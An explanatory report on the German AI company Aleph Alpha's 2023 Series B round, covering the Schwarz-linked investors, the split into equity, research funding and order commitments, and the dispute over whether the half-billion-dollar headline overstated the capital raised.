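# The Schwarz Group and Aleph Alpha's 2023 Series B funding round

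## The November 2023 round and the Schwarz organisations behind it

Aleph Alpha is a German artificial intelligence company that builds large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. On 6 November 2023 it announced a Series B round of more than 500 million US dollars. A Series B is usually a start-up's second major sale of shares to investors. The lead investors were Bosch Ventures, the venture capital arm of the engineering group Bosch; the companies of the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland; and the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (Ipai), a technology park in Heilbronn that Schwarz organisations helped to set up. In July 2024 Aleph Alpha broke the sum down into 110 million euros of equity, 300 million of research funding and 60 million of order commitments. It is disputed whether all of this counts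 as money raised. In September 2026 the company agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

### Aleph Alpha before the round

Jonas Andrulis, a former engineer at SAP and Apple, started Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, according to Bloomberg's *German Giants Pour Over $500 Million Into AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023). The company was founded in 2019, and its models were called Luminous. It offered its customers, which were companies and public authorities, sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state or company can run under its own control and law, without depending on foreign providers.

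In practice, this meant customers could choose where the software ran. They could rent the models as an online service, or install them in a cloud of their choice or on their own machines. *Sovereign and trustworthy AI is at the core* (Hotard, 2023), an article for the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, described one such installation at an unnamed federal government agency. The agency used Luminous on its own premises to analyse, summarise and write documents critical for national security, and its confidential data stayed within the agency.

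The company had done this on little money. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, a written statement for a May 2023 hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee, Andrulis put its funding to date at 28 million euros. He called that three orders of magnitude below the capitalisation of OpenAI, which he put at 20 billion. Most of the 28 million came from a 2021 round that Bloomberg put at 23 million euros. Andrulis also told the committee that public-private partnerships could help European developers at particular points but could not match American spending by themselves, and that Europe also needed strong commercial players. Six months later, several of Germany's largest companies had invested in Aleph Alpha.

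### How a Series B works

In an ordinary Series B, the company sells new shares to investors for cash. The two sides agree on a price per share, which implies a value for the whole company.

Suppose a start-up has 800,000 shares and sells 200,000 new ones at 500 euros each, raising 100 million euros. It now has a million shares worth 500 euros each, so its post-money valuation (the value of the whole company, including the new money) is 500 million euros. The new investors own a fifth of the company, and someone who held 10 percent before the sale now holds 8 percent. Dividing the money raised by the new investors' fraction of the company, here 100 million euros by 0.2, gives the same valuation.

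Equity is money that investors pay in exchange for shares. The company can generally spend it as it sees fit and does not have to pay it back. On a German company's balance sheet, most of it goes into the capital reserve (*Kapitalrücklage*), which mainly holds what shareholders paid above the nominal value of their shares.

A funding package can include research grants and order commitments as well as equity investment. A research grant is non-dilutive, meaning the company issues no new shares for it and the existing owners keep their percentages, but the money is normally tied to a purpose. An order commitment is an investor's promise to buy the company's products later, which the company must then deliver. Neither has a price per share, so neither implies a valuation.

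The valuation implied by the round depends heavily on how much of the money bought shares. The headline sum was equivalent to 466 million euros. If all of it had bought a 20 percent stake, a percentage chosen only for illustration, Aleph Alpha would have been worth 2.33 billion euros. If only 110 million had gone towards that stake, the company would have been worth 550 million.

### The announcement

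Aleph Alpha (2023) announced the "successful signing" of the round from Berlin. Signing binds the parties by contract, but investors pay the money at closing or later, sometimes in instalments. Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's IT division, published its own announcement with a photograph showing the investors' representatives with Robert Habeck, then the federal minister for economic affairs, and the head of Baden-Württemberg's state chancellery.

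There were seven new investors:

- Ipai, Bosch Ventures and the companies of the Schwarz Group, as leaders
- SAP, the German maker of business software
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American maker of servers and supercomputers, through its venture arm Hewlett Packard Pathfinder
- Burda Principal Investments, which belongs to the German media group Burda
- Christ & Company Consulting, a Berlin firm under the chairmanship of Harald Christ

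Earlier backers completed what Aleph Alpha called an oversubscribed round, meaning that investors had offered more than it sought. One of them was the venture capital firm UVC Partners, which had co-led the company's Series A, its first major round, in 2021. UVC Partners described its new contribution as substantial in *Aleph Alpha raises follow-on investment of more than half a billion* (2023). But it also said that it typically invests at most 30 million euros in any one company, which would be about 6 percent of the total, so most of the money had to come from elsewhere.

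Aleph Alpha said it would use the money for research on foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications), product features for business-critical settings, and commercialisation with selected partners. It wrote that the total included "a substantial investment in applied research by Ipai" and "preconsumption licenses" (order commitments) with the industrial members of the consortium, but gave no amount for either. It therefore did not present the whole sum as a sale of shares.

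Bloomberg Law's *Schwarz, Bosch Invest in AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023) cited a report in the business newspaper Handelsblatt that the sum was 466 million euros and that a large part of it was a capital commitment from Ipai. Bloomberg also noted that the announcement contained no new valuation. Start-ups often keep their valuations private, but this round was not all equity, and the valuation was the one figure from which an outsider might have worked out how much of the total had bought shares.

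The investors described the deal differently. Bosch's press release, published by EuropaWire as *Bosch Ventures and Partners Invest Over $500 Million in AI Startup* (2023), referred to Aleph Alpha receiving "more than USD 500 million in funding" and did not mention research packages or licences. The Schwarz Group's release, Schwarz Digits' *Artificial intelligence* (2023), gave neither the total amount nor the group's own share.

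SAP had already announced an investment in Aleph Alpha that summer. Mastering SAP's *SAP Invests in Leading Generative AI innovators* (2023) reported it on 18 July. SAP described it as one of three direct investments, alongside Anthropic and Cohere, and gave no amounts. In November Aleph Alpha nevertheless listed SAP among its new investors, and the list has seven names only if SAP is included. Most likely, SAP's July investment was an early part of the Series B, which Aleph Alpha later announced as a whole. SAP may instead have invested twice and been "new" only in comparison with the 2021 round. In either case, there is no good reason to add the July investment to the half billion.

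### Who is who among the Schwarz organisations

Four organisations linked to Dieter Schwarz, the billionaire who built up Lidl, are relevant here. They are easy to confuse, but they have different managers and partly different funding.

The Schwarz Group is a family of companies with no single operating company at the top. It had 1,290 companies at the end of February 2026 and sales of 185.6 billion euros in the year to that date, according to its sustainability report, *Nachhaltigkeitsbericht der Unternehmen der Schwarz Gruppe*. Lidl, Kaufland and the other divisions each have their own executive board. Schwarz Unternehmenstreuhand KG, a partnership whose general partner is Gerd Chrzanowski, supervises them. This structure probably explains why the list of lead investors used the odd phrase "the companies of Schwarz Group". The announcements did not specify which legal entity was investing.

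**Schwarz Digits** is one of those divisions, so the group owns and controls it. Its cloud service, STACKIT, rents out computing power and storage. In November 2023, STACKIT was a brand of Schwarz IT, a unit within the division, according to a partnership announcement by the German IT company DATAGROUP (2023).

**The Dieter Schwarz Foundation** is separate from the Schwarz Group's divisions. Schwarz set it up in 1999 as a non-profit limited company to promote education and science, and it has its own managing directors. But its income comes from the parent companies of Lidl and Kaufland, which distribute part of their profits to it through a holding company.

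**Ipai** is the hardest to classify. It began as an entry in a competition that the state of Baden-Württemberg opened in 2020 for an AI innovation park. According to Ipai (2022), the winner would receive 50 million euros of public funding and contribute 50 million of its own. Heilbronn won, and on 27 July 2021 the state cabinet approved up to 50 million euros, with the Heilbronn consortium to contribute at least as much, according to Wirtschaft Digital Baden-Württemberg's *AI Innovation Park Baden-Württemberg*, a page from the state's digital economy initiative. Stadt Heilbronn's *Lokale Identität und internationale Strahlkraft* (2023), a press release from the city, listed the consortium's members in March 2023 as two municipal bodies, the city and its housing company Stadtsiedlung Heilbronn, and two Schwarz members, the Dieter Schwarz Foundation and the companies of the Schwarz Group. The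 city did not give their stakes or votes, so the list alone does not show who controls Ipai.

Accounts of who pays for it conflict:

- Cyber Valley, a research network in the same state, credited the state with the initial funding and the four consortium members with support.
- In VDE dialog's *A bird’s eye view of the IPAI* (2025), the foundation is the main funder.
- The news agency dpa, in *Heilbronn to become a centre for artificial intelligence* (2025), called the Schwarz Group the main investor, with the state and the foundation in support.

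Timing explains some of this. The state's 50 million helped start the park, whereas dpa was writing about a campus for 5,000 people costing around 3 billion euros. But VDE dialog and dpa described the same campus about six months apart and still disagreed on whether the foundation or the retail group was the main payer. Chancellor Friedrich Merz didn't name a main payer. In a speech published by the federal government, he thanked the foundation, the group, the state and the city together and called the project a public-private partnership.

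The state and the consortium had earmarked roughly 100 million euros for Ipai's construction phase, far less than the 300 million euros of research funding in Aleph Alpha's later breakdown. The research funding therefore most likely came from the Schwarz side, either the foundation or the group. If so, two of the three lead investors drew largely on the Schwarz retail fortune, and Bosch was the only lead investor without a tie to it.

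### Why a retailer wanted a language-model company

The Schwarz Group had set up Schwarz Digits on 29 September 2023, less than six weeks before the Aleph Alpha announcement. The new division had 7,500 employees and brought together several existing businesses, among them STACKIT, the cybersecurity firm XM Cyber and the online shops of Lidl and Kaufland (Schwarz Group, 2023). The group wanted to depend as little as possible on IT providers from outside Europe, and it had decided to build its own alternatives, which it also wanted to sell. Christian Müller, one of the division's two heads, said that it offered outside customers only what had proved stable in the group's own systems. Chrzanowski put the group's spending on strategic projects and new business areas at roughly 8 billion euros a year. The entire Aleph Alpha round, including other investors' money, would have been about 6 percent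 of that.

An LLM company fitted both halves of this plan. In the November announcement, Rolf Schumann, the other head of Schwarz Digits, called Aleph Alpha "a perfect fit" with STACKIT and XM Cyber. He expected the technology to improve digital services for the group's own companies and its external customers. Schumann did not spell out the commercial logic, but a cloud provider marketed mainly on its independence from American technology has a gap in its range if it can offer only American language models.

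Schwarz Digits mentioned administration, retail processes, food production, recycling and customer service as internal uses for AI, and Schumann spoke of simplifying employees' work. The company named no product, date or savings target, so these were areas of interest more than plans. It also required its partners to accept an "AI Codex", an internal code of ethics for the use of AI. Schumann left in July 2026, by mutual agreement according to the Schwarz Group.

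HPE's reasons were more concrete, because it was already in business with Aleph Alpha. In June 2023 it had chosen Luminous as the basis of GreenLake for Large Language Models, its first AI cloud service, and Aleph Alpha trained Luminous on an HPE supercomputer. HPE was therefore supplier, reseller and shareholder at once. Hotard, then the head of its supercomputing and AI business, wrote that benchmarks put Luminous, which HPE sold, on a par with the world's leading models.

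Like Schwarz, Bosch spoke of sovereignty. Tanja Rückert, a member of its management board, called the active development of generative AI "crucial for Europe's technological sovereignty". Bosch planned joint applications for its staff and customers, and it valued being able to run Aleph Alpha's software in its own data centres, where confidential data would be safer. According to the same release, carried by EuropaWire, Bosch was also working on generative AI with Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division AWS. SAP had similarly backed Anthropic and Cohere as well as Aleph Alpha. Both companies were large customers adding a European supplier to their existing ones, and neither had promised to make Aleph Alpha its main supplier.

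## The company's case that it raised more than half a billion dollars

Aleph Alpha did not confirm the breakdown of the half billion until late July 2024, more than eight months after the announcement. The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024), citing the magazine Gründerszene, listed 110 million euros of equity, 300 million of research funding and 60 million of order commitments. The total was 470 million euros, which the company said was worth more than 500 million dollars on the date of signing.

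The company's conversion from euros to dollars is accurate. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg Law equated 466 million euros with 500 million dollars, a rate of about 1.073 dollars to the euro. At that rate, the package comes to 504 million dollars.

| Part of the package | Million euros | Million dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 110 | 118 | 23% |
| Research funding | 300 | 322 | 64% |
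| Order commitments | 60 | 64 | 13% |
| Total | 470 | 504 | 100% |

The total exceeds half a billion dollars by only about 4 million, so the headline is true only if all three parts count. The total would have been 440 million dollars without the order commitments, the smallest part, or 182 million without the research funding alone.

### How the research funding works

Aleph Alpha itself was not going to receive the 300 million euros. The money was for a separate company, Aleph Alpha Research, and Aleph Alpha would benefit by selling what that company developed. Going by Aleph Alpha's *Lighthouse for sovereign AI development in Germany* (2024), a press release from the same week as the breakdown, the arrangement works like this:

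1. Aleph Alpha Research receives 300 million euros for long-term research and development.
2. It develops language models, cheaper ways of adapting them to new languages and specialist fields, and tools for tracing and auditing what a model does.
3. It makes the models, algorithms and training code freely available for research and education.
4. Aleph Alpha holds an exclusive licence to commercialise all the results.

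Aleph Alpha and Ipai had announced a research partnership in Heilbronn on 29 August 2023, ten weeks before the Series B. Nemitz (2023) reported in *Aleph Alpha and Ipai establish strategic partnership for AI research* that they wanted to build a European platform for applied AI. Reinhold Geilsdörfer of the Dieter Schwarz Foundation called the partnership "an excellent fit" for Ipai's further development. Nobody gave an amount for the partnership. Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI, wrote in *Heilbronn Seeks to Become Europe’s Biggest AI Ecosystem* of a sum "in the nine-figure range", but this was for the whole project, including a 30-hectare research park.

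Handelsblatt gave more detail that summer, reporting that more than 300 million euros would go into the cooperation over ten years and that Aleph Alpha would benefit "indirectly", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Aleph Alpha's alleged 500-million financing and the background*, an English version of an investigation by the business magazine Capital. This was almost certainly the same money. So Aleph Alpha did not invent the research funding in 2024 to make its total add up, but the funding was also not entirely new when the company counted it in the round in November 2023.

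In its November 2023 release, Aleph Alpha attributed the research investment to Ipai. In July 2024 it credited only "the investor consortium". Bloomberg's *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) described the 300 million as a ten-year research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. These accounts are compatible because the foundation co-initiated Ipai. *Half a billion for AI start-up Aleph Alpha*, a story by the news agency dpa that ran in Aussiedlerbote and reported the capital commitment, had called Ipai "a project of the Dieter Schwarz Foundation". Most likely the foundation supplied the money and Ipai was the partner that Aleph Alpha named in public.

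According to Aleph Alpha's release, Aleph Alpha Research is owned by the non-profit IPAI Foundation, a different body from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. The Decoder called the company a "research subsidiary" and Aleph Alpha called it its "research arm", but it is not a subsidiary in the ordinary legal sense, which requires control by a parent company. Most of what the IPAI Foundation presents to the public is education and outreach, such as an AI visitor centre in Heilbronn, an annual festival and a residency for postdoctoral researchers. Aleph Alpha did not say who controls the foundation, and through it the research company.

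In practice, the laboratory stayed close to Aleph Alpha. Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of Aleph Alpha, led it with Yasser Jadidi, who had worked at AWS and before that had headed AI research at Bosch. The laboratory was to choose its academic and industrial projects "in close coordination with Aleph Alpha". "Subsidiary" therefore fairly describes how the two companies worked together, but not the laboratory's ownership.

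The Decoder dated the company's founding to December 2022, in an article that also described it as newly founded. Aleph Alpha wrote in July 2024 that it "has founded" the company, without giving a date, and that the initial funding came with "the investment round in December 2023". A founding in December 2022 would have preceded the Ipai partnership by eight months, so The Decoder may have meant 2023. Someone may also have renamed an existing company. Neither The Decoder nor Aleph Alpha cited an entry in the commercial register, and the founding date remains uncertain. Aleph Alpha had announced the signing of the round on 6 November, so "December 2023" probably refers to the closing.

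Aleph Alpha told The Decoder that the funds came with no conditions and were available exclusively to the research company. Limiting the money to the research company is a considerable restriction, since Aleph Alpha could not spend it on salespeople, customer support or its own debts. The company probably meant that the funder had set no milestones.

The ten-year term also lowers the value of the foundation's money, because money that arrives later is worth less than money today. If the foundation pays in equal parts, which nobody has confirmed, Aleph Alpha Research gets 30 million euros a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, ten such payments, the first after a year, are worth about 232 million euros at the outset, which would make the whole package worth about 431 million dollars. The headline is not false on this account, since funding announcements normally use undiscounted sums, but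 few start-ups receive most of a Series B over ten years.

Handelsblatt pointed out in 2023 that other companies could also profit from the research, because the partners intended to publish all joint results. Aleph Alpha's licence terms largely remove that problem for the company. When Aleph Alpha Research (2024) published files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it allowed their use only for a "Non-Commercial and Non-Administrative purpose". Universities could study the models for free, but manufacturers could not use them in their business on those terms. "Non-Administrative" also appears to exclude public authorities, which were among Aleph Alpha's main customers. Manufacturers and authorities that wanted to use the technology would have to go to Aleph Alpha.

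The best reason to count the research funding is that somebody else was paying for research, which an AI company has to fund anyway, while Aleph Alpha kept the right to sell the results. But the copyright notice on the files names IPAI Aleph Alpha Research GmbH, so the models do not belong to Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha has not published the licence's price or duration, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the 300 million euros' worth of research it can expect to turn into income.

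### How much came from the Schwarz side

If the Dieter Schwarz Foundation paid for the research, Schwarz-linked money made up at least 64 percent of the package. That figure excludes the equity the Schwarz Group's companies bought and any orders they may have placed.

The state of Baden-Württemberg had also promised Ipai up to 50 million euros in public money to set up the park. Even if all of it had gone to Aleph Alpha Research, and the foundation had paid the rest, the Schwarz-linked part would still have been 250 of 470 million euros, or 53 percent.

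The Schwarz Group's part of the 110 million euros of equity is not public. The group's 2023 press release on the investment gave no amount. When Schwarz Group (2026) announced in January 2026 that it planned to buy Bosch's shares in Aleph Alpha, it gave neither a price nor the size of its own stake. The magazine WirtschaftsWoche put the group's holding that month at just under 14 percent and Bosch's at about 6 percent, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*. These are percentages of the whole company, and the Schwarz Group may have bought some of its shares after the Series B, so what each investor paid in 2023 cannot be worked out from them. If both had bought all their shares in that round at the same price, the Schwarz Group would have paid a little more than twice as much as Bosch.

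The Schwarz organisations had more influence than their shares suggest. Their stakes were modest next to the 28 percent that Andrulis still held, but from 2023 on a Schwarz foundation also paid for Aleph Alpha's research through a grant that brought no shares. WirtschaftsWoche also reported that the Schwarz Group and Bosch had received veto rights on certain issues when they first invested.

### The arguments for counting the whole sum

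Aleph Alpha mainly argued that it had never kept the composition of the round secret. When Capital asked about the missing money in 2024, a spokesperson pointed to Handelsblatt's 2023 report on the Ipai partnership and a Financial Times article from November 2023. The Financial Times had reported that only a quarter of the money was equity and that the rest consisted of research grants and commitments to joint business development. That share is close to the 23 percent in the later breakdown. Aleph Alpha's own release had also mentioned applied research and "preconsumption licenses".

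A careful reader could therefore have known from the start that most of the sum was not equity, but the proportion came from the Financial Times. Aleph Alpha opened its release by stating that it had "raised more than 500 million US Dollars" from investors, and mentioned the other components further down without giving amounts. The company's defence is stronger against the charge of concealment than against the charge of giving a misleading impression.

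A separate argument for the order commitments is that a young company needs customers as much as capital. Bergen reported that Aleph Alpha's 2023 sales were just under a million euros, so the 60 million in promised orders was more than sixty times its annual revenue. Rolf Schumann of Schwarz Digits made the general argument in 2026, saying that promising German AI companies needed support "with orders and investments". Bergen called the 60 million "revenue guarantees", which suggests that the investors had to pay whether or not they needed the software, but the contracts are not public, so this is unclear. Either way, Aleph Alpha has to bear the cost of delivering the software, and will book the same 60 million again as revenue when it does.

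Another argument is that the research grant was non-dilutive, which can make a large difference to the existing owners. In October 2025 Handelsblatt put Aleph Alpha's most recent valuation at around half a billion euros, according to heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. As an illustration, if this was the post-money valuation of the Series B, the company was worth 390 million euros before the 110 million came in, and the buyers of the new shares received 22 percent. If Aleph Alpha had also raised the 300 million for research by selling shares at the same price, the buyers would have put in 410 million and received 51 percent, and the earlier owners would have lost their majority.

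So the grant was valuable to Andrulis and the early investors, but Aleph Alpha could not own the laboratory built with the money or change its plans if the research disappointed. It could have done both if it had raised the 300 million euros by selling shares.

In early 2024, Andrulis told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that the money "will flow completely and is not limited or artificially inflated" by computing power or the like, in Aussiedlerbote's translation. He was alluding to cloud providers that invest in AI developers. They often contribute computing time on their own machines, or expect the developer to spend the investment there, so part of the money returns to them as sales. Andrulis, whose company had turned down an offer from the chipmaker Intel, told Bergen that he preferred a deal that didn't require buying computing resources from investors.

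Andrulis appears to have been right that the round included no computing credits. None of the three parts in the breakdown consists of them, and no critic has produced evidence of any. His words "will flow completely" are harder to defend. They fit the equity, but the research money would go to another company over ten years, and the order money depended on Aleph Alpha having something to deliver. The order commitments also somewhat resemble the practice he rejected, since both tie an investor's contribution to a sale, but here Aleph Alpha was the seller, which is a better position than being the buyer.

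Andre Retterath, who chaired Aleph Alpha's board, told Bergen that the deal was "the most attractive" he had seen in generative AI. As chair he was hardly neutral, and he did not publish the terms needed to compare it with other deals. His judgement is plausible from the shareholders' point of view, because they had to give up so little of the company.

Retterath also responded to the complaint that Aleph Alpha had never disclosed a valuation, saying that the unusual structure made one difficult to calculate. Strictly speaking, a valuation could be calculated from the price of the new shares, and Handelsblatt presumably arrived at its figure in much that way. But the structure did make such a valuation hard to interpret. Anyone who bought shares in November 2023 was buying into a company with ten years of research paid for and 60 million euros of orders promised, so the share price reflected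 those promises as well as the business itself. And because the Schwarz side was both buying shares and funding the research, it may have accepted a higher or lower share price than an investor with no other stake in the deal.

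## The critics' case that the figure was inflated, and what the accounts show

On the day of the announcement, several newspapers between them published most of the points that critics later raised against the half-billion figure. Nobody published how much equity Aleph Alpha had received until eight months later.

### How the press reported the round

The first reports described a much smaller deal. On 30 June 2023, the start-up news site deutsche-startups.de ran a headline that Aleph Alpha was raising 100 million, according to the site's archive page *Aleph Alpha*. The headline gave no currency.

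Later that summer, Handelsblatt reported on the more than 300 million euros for the Ipai research partnership. The article's contents are taken second-hand from Aussiedlerbote's translation of Capital's July 2024 investigation. If Capital summarised the article correctly, Handelsblatt had established before the Series B was announced how much research money there would be, how long it would run, and that it would not go directly to the company.

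In November Handelsblatt put the whole round at 466 million euros. Readers who remembered the 300 million in the summer article could have worked out that 166 million was left for everything else. The company's later breakdown gives 170 million for that remainder.

The Financial Times went further and reported that about a quarter of the money was equity. Capital is again the source for that share, but *German generative AI startup Aleph Alpha raised $500M+*, an entry on the AI news site Ben's Bites, reproduces the newspaper's summary line, which lists an "equity injection, research grants and commitments to joint business development". A quarter of 500 million dollars is about 116 million euros, only 6 million more than the company later confirmed.

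Few other outlets picked this up. The Decoder's *Aleph Alpha raises more than $500 million in Series B financing round* opened by reporting that the company had "secured" the sum. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, called it "fresh cash" and said it was unusually large for a Series B. The Fast Mode, a trade site, followed the press release closely.

The journalist Thomas Knüwer published the first detailed criticism on his blog on 25 June 2024. The Decoder reported two days later that one of his sources had access to the term sheet, the document that sets out the main conditions of an investment. According to this source, the new investors paid roughly 100 million dollars for a stake of about 20 percent. Knüwer also compared the German and English versions of the press release. The German version used the terms "contributions" and "investment package", while the English version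 described "funding" exceeding half a billion dollars. Aleph Alpha declined to comment.

Capital followed on 9 July, citing internal documents. Aleph Alpha's unpublished annual accounts for 2023 showed that less than 110 million euros had gone into the company in the round, and the company had asked for only 100 million dollars in a presentation for investors. The start-up magazine Gründerszene published the company's three-part breakdown the same day, and The Decoder added it to its own article on 26 July.

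The two findings support each other, because Knüwer's source had seen the contract terms and Capital had seen the books. Nobody seriously disputed the equity figure after Aleph Alpha confirmed 110 million euros in equity, and the argument since then has been about the other 360 million.

### The critics' arguments

Knüwer's main objection was that an order is revenue, not investment. He was right, and Aleph Alpha's own term, "preconsumption licenses", describes a sale. But the orders made up only 13 percent of the package.

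The Decoder suggested that an honest headline would have been an investment of 100 million dollars with a potential turnover of 400 million. The second figure overstated the orders about sixfold. Most of that money turned out to be the research grant, but the critics did not know this in June 2024.

The grant therefore matters far more to the critics' case. They argue that money paid to a separate research body is not the company's capital. If Aleph Alpha had gone bankrupt in 2025, its creditors could have claimed what was left of the 110 million euros, but not the research money, which belonged to a company that the IPAI Foundation owned. Aleph Alpha had a licence to sell the research results, and the value of that licence depends on how good the research turns out to be. An equity investor, by contrast, hands over the full 300 million euros whether or not the research succeeds.

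Handelsblatt objected that other companies could profit from the research too. The non-commercial licence on the published models only partly prevents this, because such a licence covers files and code, and a competitor can usually write its own version of a method described in a research paper. Aleph Alpha has a head start on whatever its laboratory publishes, and can probably consult the laboratory's staff, but other companies can use the ideas too.

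Critics disagreed about how unusual this was. Capital conceded that AI start-ups often present their funding as somewhat larger than it is, for instance when they trade shares for computing power. The Decoder noted that OpenAI and Anthropic receive computing resources from their cloud partners, but wrote that such resources are not typically part of a traditional funding round. The comparison is less favourable to Aleph Alpha than it looks, because neither the research grant nor the orders bought any shares. A cloud provider that exchanges computing time for shares is still buying them, at a price that depends on what the computing time is worth.

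The harshest criticism came from the technology analyst Philipp Klöckner, quoted in Capital. He thought the company had added up every kind of money, contract and promise it could find for "a big PR stunt". He believed the aim was to prove that Germany could put together a huge AI project, but that the result showed nobody there could raise such sums.

Capital's other findings give some support to the first half of this claim. Aleph Alpha had been looking for 100 million dollars, and reports of a 100 million round were circulating in June 2023. The Ipai partnership became public in August as a separate project. By November the two appeared as a single figure. The company or its investors seem to have combined an ordinary share sale with an existing research deal. Andrulis and the spokesperson never explained why.

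But the investor presentation also supports the company's side. At the exchange rate of the day, 110 million euros was 118 million dollars, so the share sale raised about 18 percent more than Aleph Alpha had sought, which fits its description of the round as oversubscribed. The company had never aimed to raise half a billion in equity, so the equity round did not fall 400 million short of its target.

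The second half of Klöckner's charge is too strong. If the Dieter Schwarz Foundation pays the full 300 million euros, somebody in Germany will have mobilised a very large sum for language-model research. But the round did not show that German investors in general would risk such sums for shares. Bergen reported that the French developer Mistral closed a 385 million euro round a month later, three and a half times the equity Aleph Alpha raised.

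Knüwer also blamed the press. Many outlets, including The Decoder by its own admission, had repeated the figure without checking it. He feared that exaggerated totals would damage the German AI sector's reputation in the long run, and saw parallels with coverage of the dotcom bubble. Nobody has measured such damage. More than two years after the breakdown came out, Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha*, an entry in a database of European funding rounds, still lists the Series B at 466 million euros and the company's total at 494 million.

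### Testing the equity figure against the accounts

Aleph Alpha has to register as a lobbyist with the German parliament, and it files its accounts there, so readers can check the 110 million euro figure without relying on the company's press office or leaked papers.

Aleph Alpha's *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, its consolidated balance sheet, also gives figures for the end of 2024. The capital reserve then stood at 138.5 million euros and the nominal capital at 58,000 euros, so shareholders had paid in about 138.6 million euros since the company was founded.

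Münster (2021), in *23 million euros for Aleph Alpha*, reported the July 2021 round and a smaller one of about five million at the start of that year, which Tech.eu puts at 5.3 million. Together they come to 28.3 million, in line with the figure of 28 million that Andrulis gave the Bundestag in May 2023. Subtracting these rounds from the total leaves 110.3 million for later funding, almost exactly the amount of equity in the company's breakdown.

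Deutsche Bank (2024) announced in November 2024 that its venture capital group had invested in Aleph Alpha, but did not disclose the amount. If the reserve at the end of 2024 included that money, the Series B raised that much less than 110.3 million. A hypothetical 3 million from the bank, for example, would put the Series B at about 107 million. Capital's "less than 110 million" would then be more accurate than the company's round number.

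But the bank's money may not have been in the reserve yet. In 2025 the nominal capital rose by 405 euros and the reserve by 4.25 million, so somebody bought new shares for about that amount. In the same year "other liabilities" fell by 4.5 million. One would expect both changes if an investor had paid in late 2024 and the company had recorded the payment as a liability until the new shares were formally registered. The accounts don't name the buyer, and the two changes could be unrelated. Either way, the uncertainty is a few million euros, far too little to change whether anyone's argument holds.

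A cruder test requires no assumptions about earlier rounds. Even if every euro in the 2024 reserve had come from the Series B, that would have been 149 million dollars, less than a third of the headline figure.

The cash figures point the same way.

| End of year | Capital reserve (million euros) | Cash at banks (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not in the 2025 filing | about 108 |
| 2024 | 138.5 | 92.8 |
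| 2025 | 142.8 | 67.8 |

Capital took the 2023 figure from the unpublished accounts. In Aussiedlerbote's translation, the 108 million euros was an increase of 6 million on the previous year. That cannot be right, because Aleph Alpha would then have had 102 million euros in the bank at the end of 2022, when it had raised only 28 million in total. The German article most likely said that cash rose from 6 million to 108 million.

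The balance sheet supports the cash figure of 108 million euros. Shareholders had paid in 138.6 million by the end of 2024, and Aleph Alpha had entered that year with accumulated losses of 29.6 million, so its equity at the end of 2023 was at most 109 million. Its cash was close to that amount, so the new shareholders had probably paid nearly all of their money within weeks of the signing. On this point, the accounts support Andrulis's assurance that the money would "flow completely".

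Capital added that the remaining money did not appear on the balance sheet. This is true, but the grant would normally be missing from Aleph Alpha's books even if the foundation had paid it in full and on time. A consolidated balance sheet covers a parent and the companies it controls, and the IPAI Foundation owns Aleph Alpha Research.

The company's declarations to parliament fit this reading. In its lobby register entry, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), Aleph Alpha reported no public grants above 10,000 euros for 2023 and no gifts at all. It declared the same for 2024 in Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) and for 2025 in the July 2026 version from the Deutscher Bundestag. So Aleph Alpha received no large public subsidy directly and did not book the foundation's money as a donation.

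### What the company was worth

Aleph Alpha never published its valuation, but Knüwer's information about the term sheet implies one. If 100 million dollars bought 20 percent of the shares, the company was worth 500 million dollars including the new money and 400 million without it.

The Decoder gave a valuation range of 500 to 625 million dollars, presumably because both of the source's figures were approximate. The upper end would follow if investors had received 16 percent for 100 million dollars, or paid 125 million for 20 percent. If they paid the confirmed equity of 118 million dollars for 20 percent, the valuation would be 590 million dollars, or 550 million euros.

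This rests on one anonymous source, but other evidence points to a similar value. Handelsblatt later estimated it at around half a billion euros. In the small share issue of 2025, buyers paid about 4.25 million euros for shares with a nominal value of 405 euros, or roughly 10,500 euros for each euro of nominal capital. At that price, the whole company, with nominal capital of 57,977 euros, would be worth about 609 million euros. The 110 million of the Series B would have bought 18 percent of the company as it stood at the end of 2024, not far from the 20 percent that Knüwer reported. This rough calculation assumes that the whole rise in the reserve came from the new shares, that they carried the same rights as the others, and that the price had not moved much since 2023, and it could easily be off by a fifth.

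Any of these valuations would have made the headline look odd. At a valuation of 590 million dollars, an equity investment of 504 million would have given the new investors 85 percent of the company, leaving only 15 percent for the founders and early backers. Aleph Alpha left out the valuation, the figure that would most quickly have shown readers that the half billion was not all equity.

### What counts as funding

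By the end of July 2024, the two sides agreed on the amounts but disagreed about what counts as part of a funding round. Knüwer and Capital counted only money exchanged for shares, which came to 110 million euros. Aleph Alpha counted any money its backers had committed to work that it could sell, which came to 470 million.

The critics have the stronger case on the English announcement. Aleph Alpha called the deal a Series B and wrote that it had "raised" the sum, and readers of business news take both terms to mean a sale of shares. The German phrase "investment package" was more accurate. The company could have avoided most of the trouble by publishing the three amounts in November 2023, when the Financial Times evidently already knew roughly what they were.

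Neither definition shows how much of the 360 million euros outside the equity has been paid. The foundation has published no payment schedule for the grant. If it pays in equal yearly instalments from the end of 2023, it would have paid about 60 million euros by the end of 2025. The payments would appear in the accounts of Aleph Alpha Research. They could appear in Aleph Alpha's own accounts only indirectly, for example if the laboratory bought services from the company, and the filed accounts do not break down revenue by customer.

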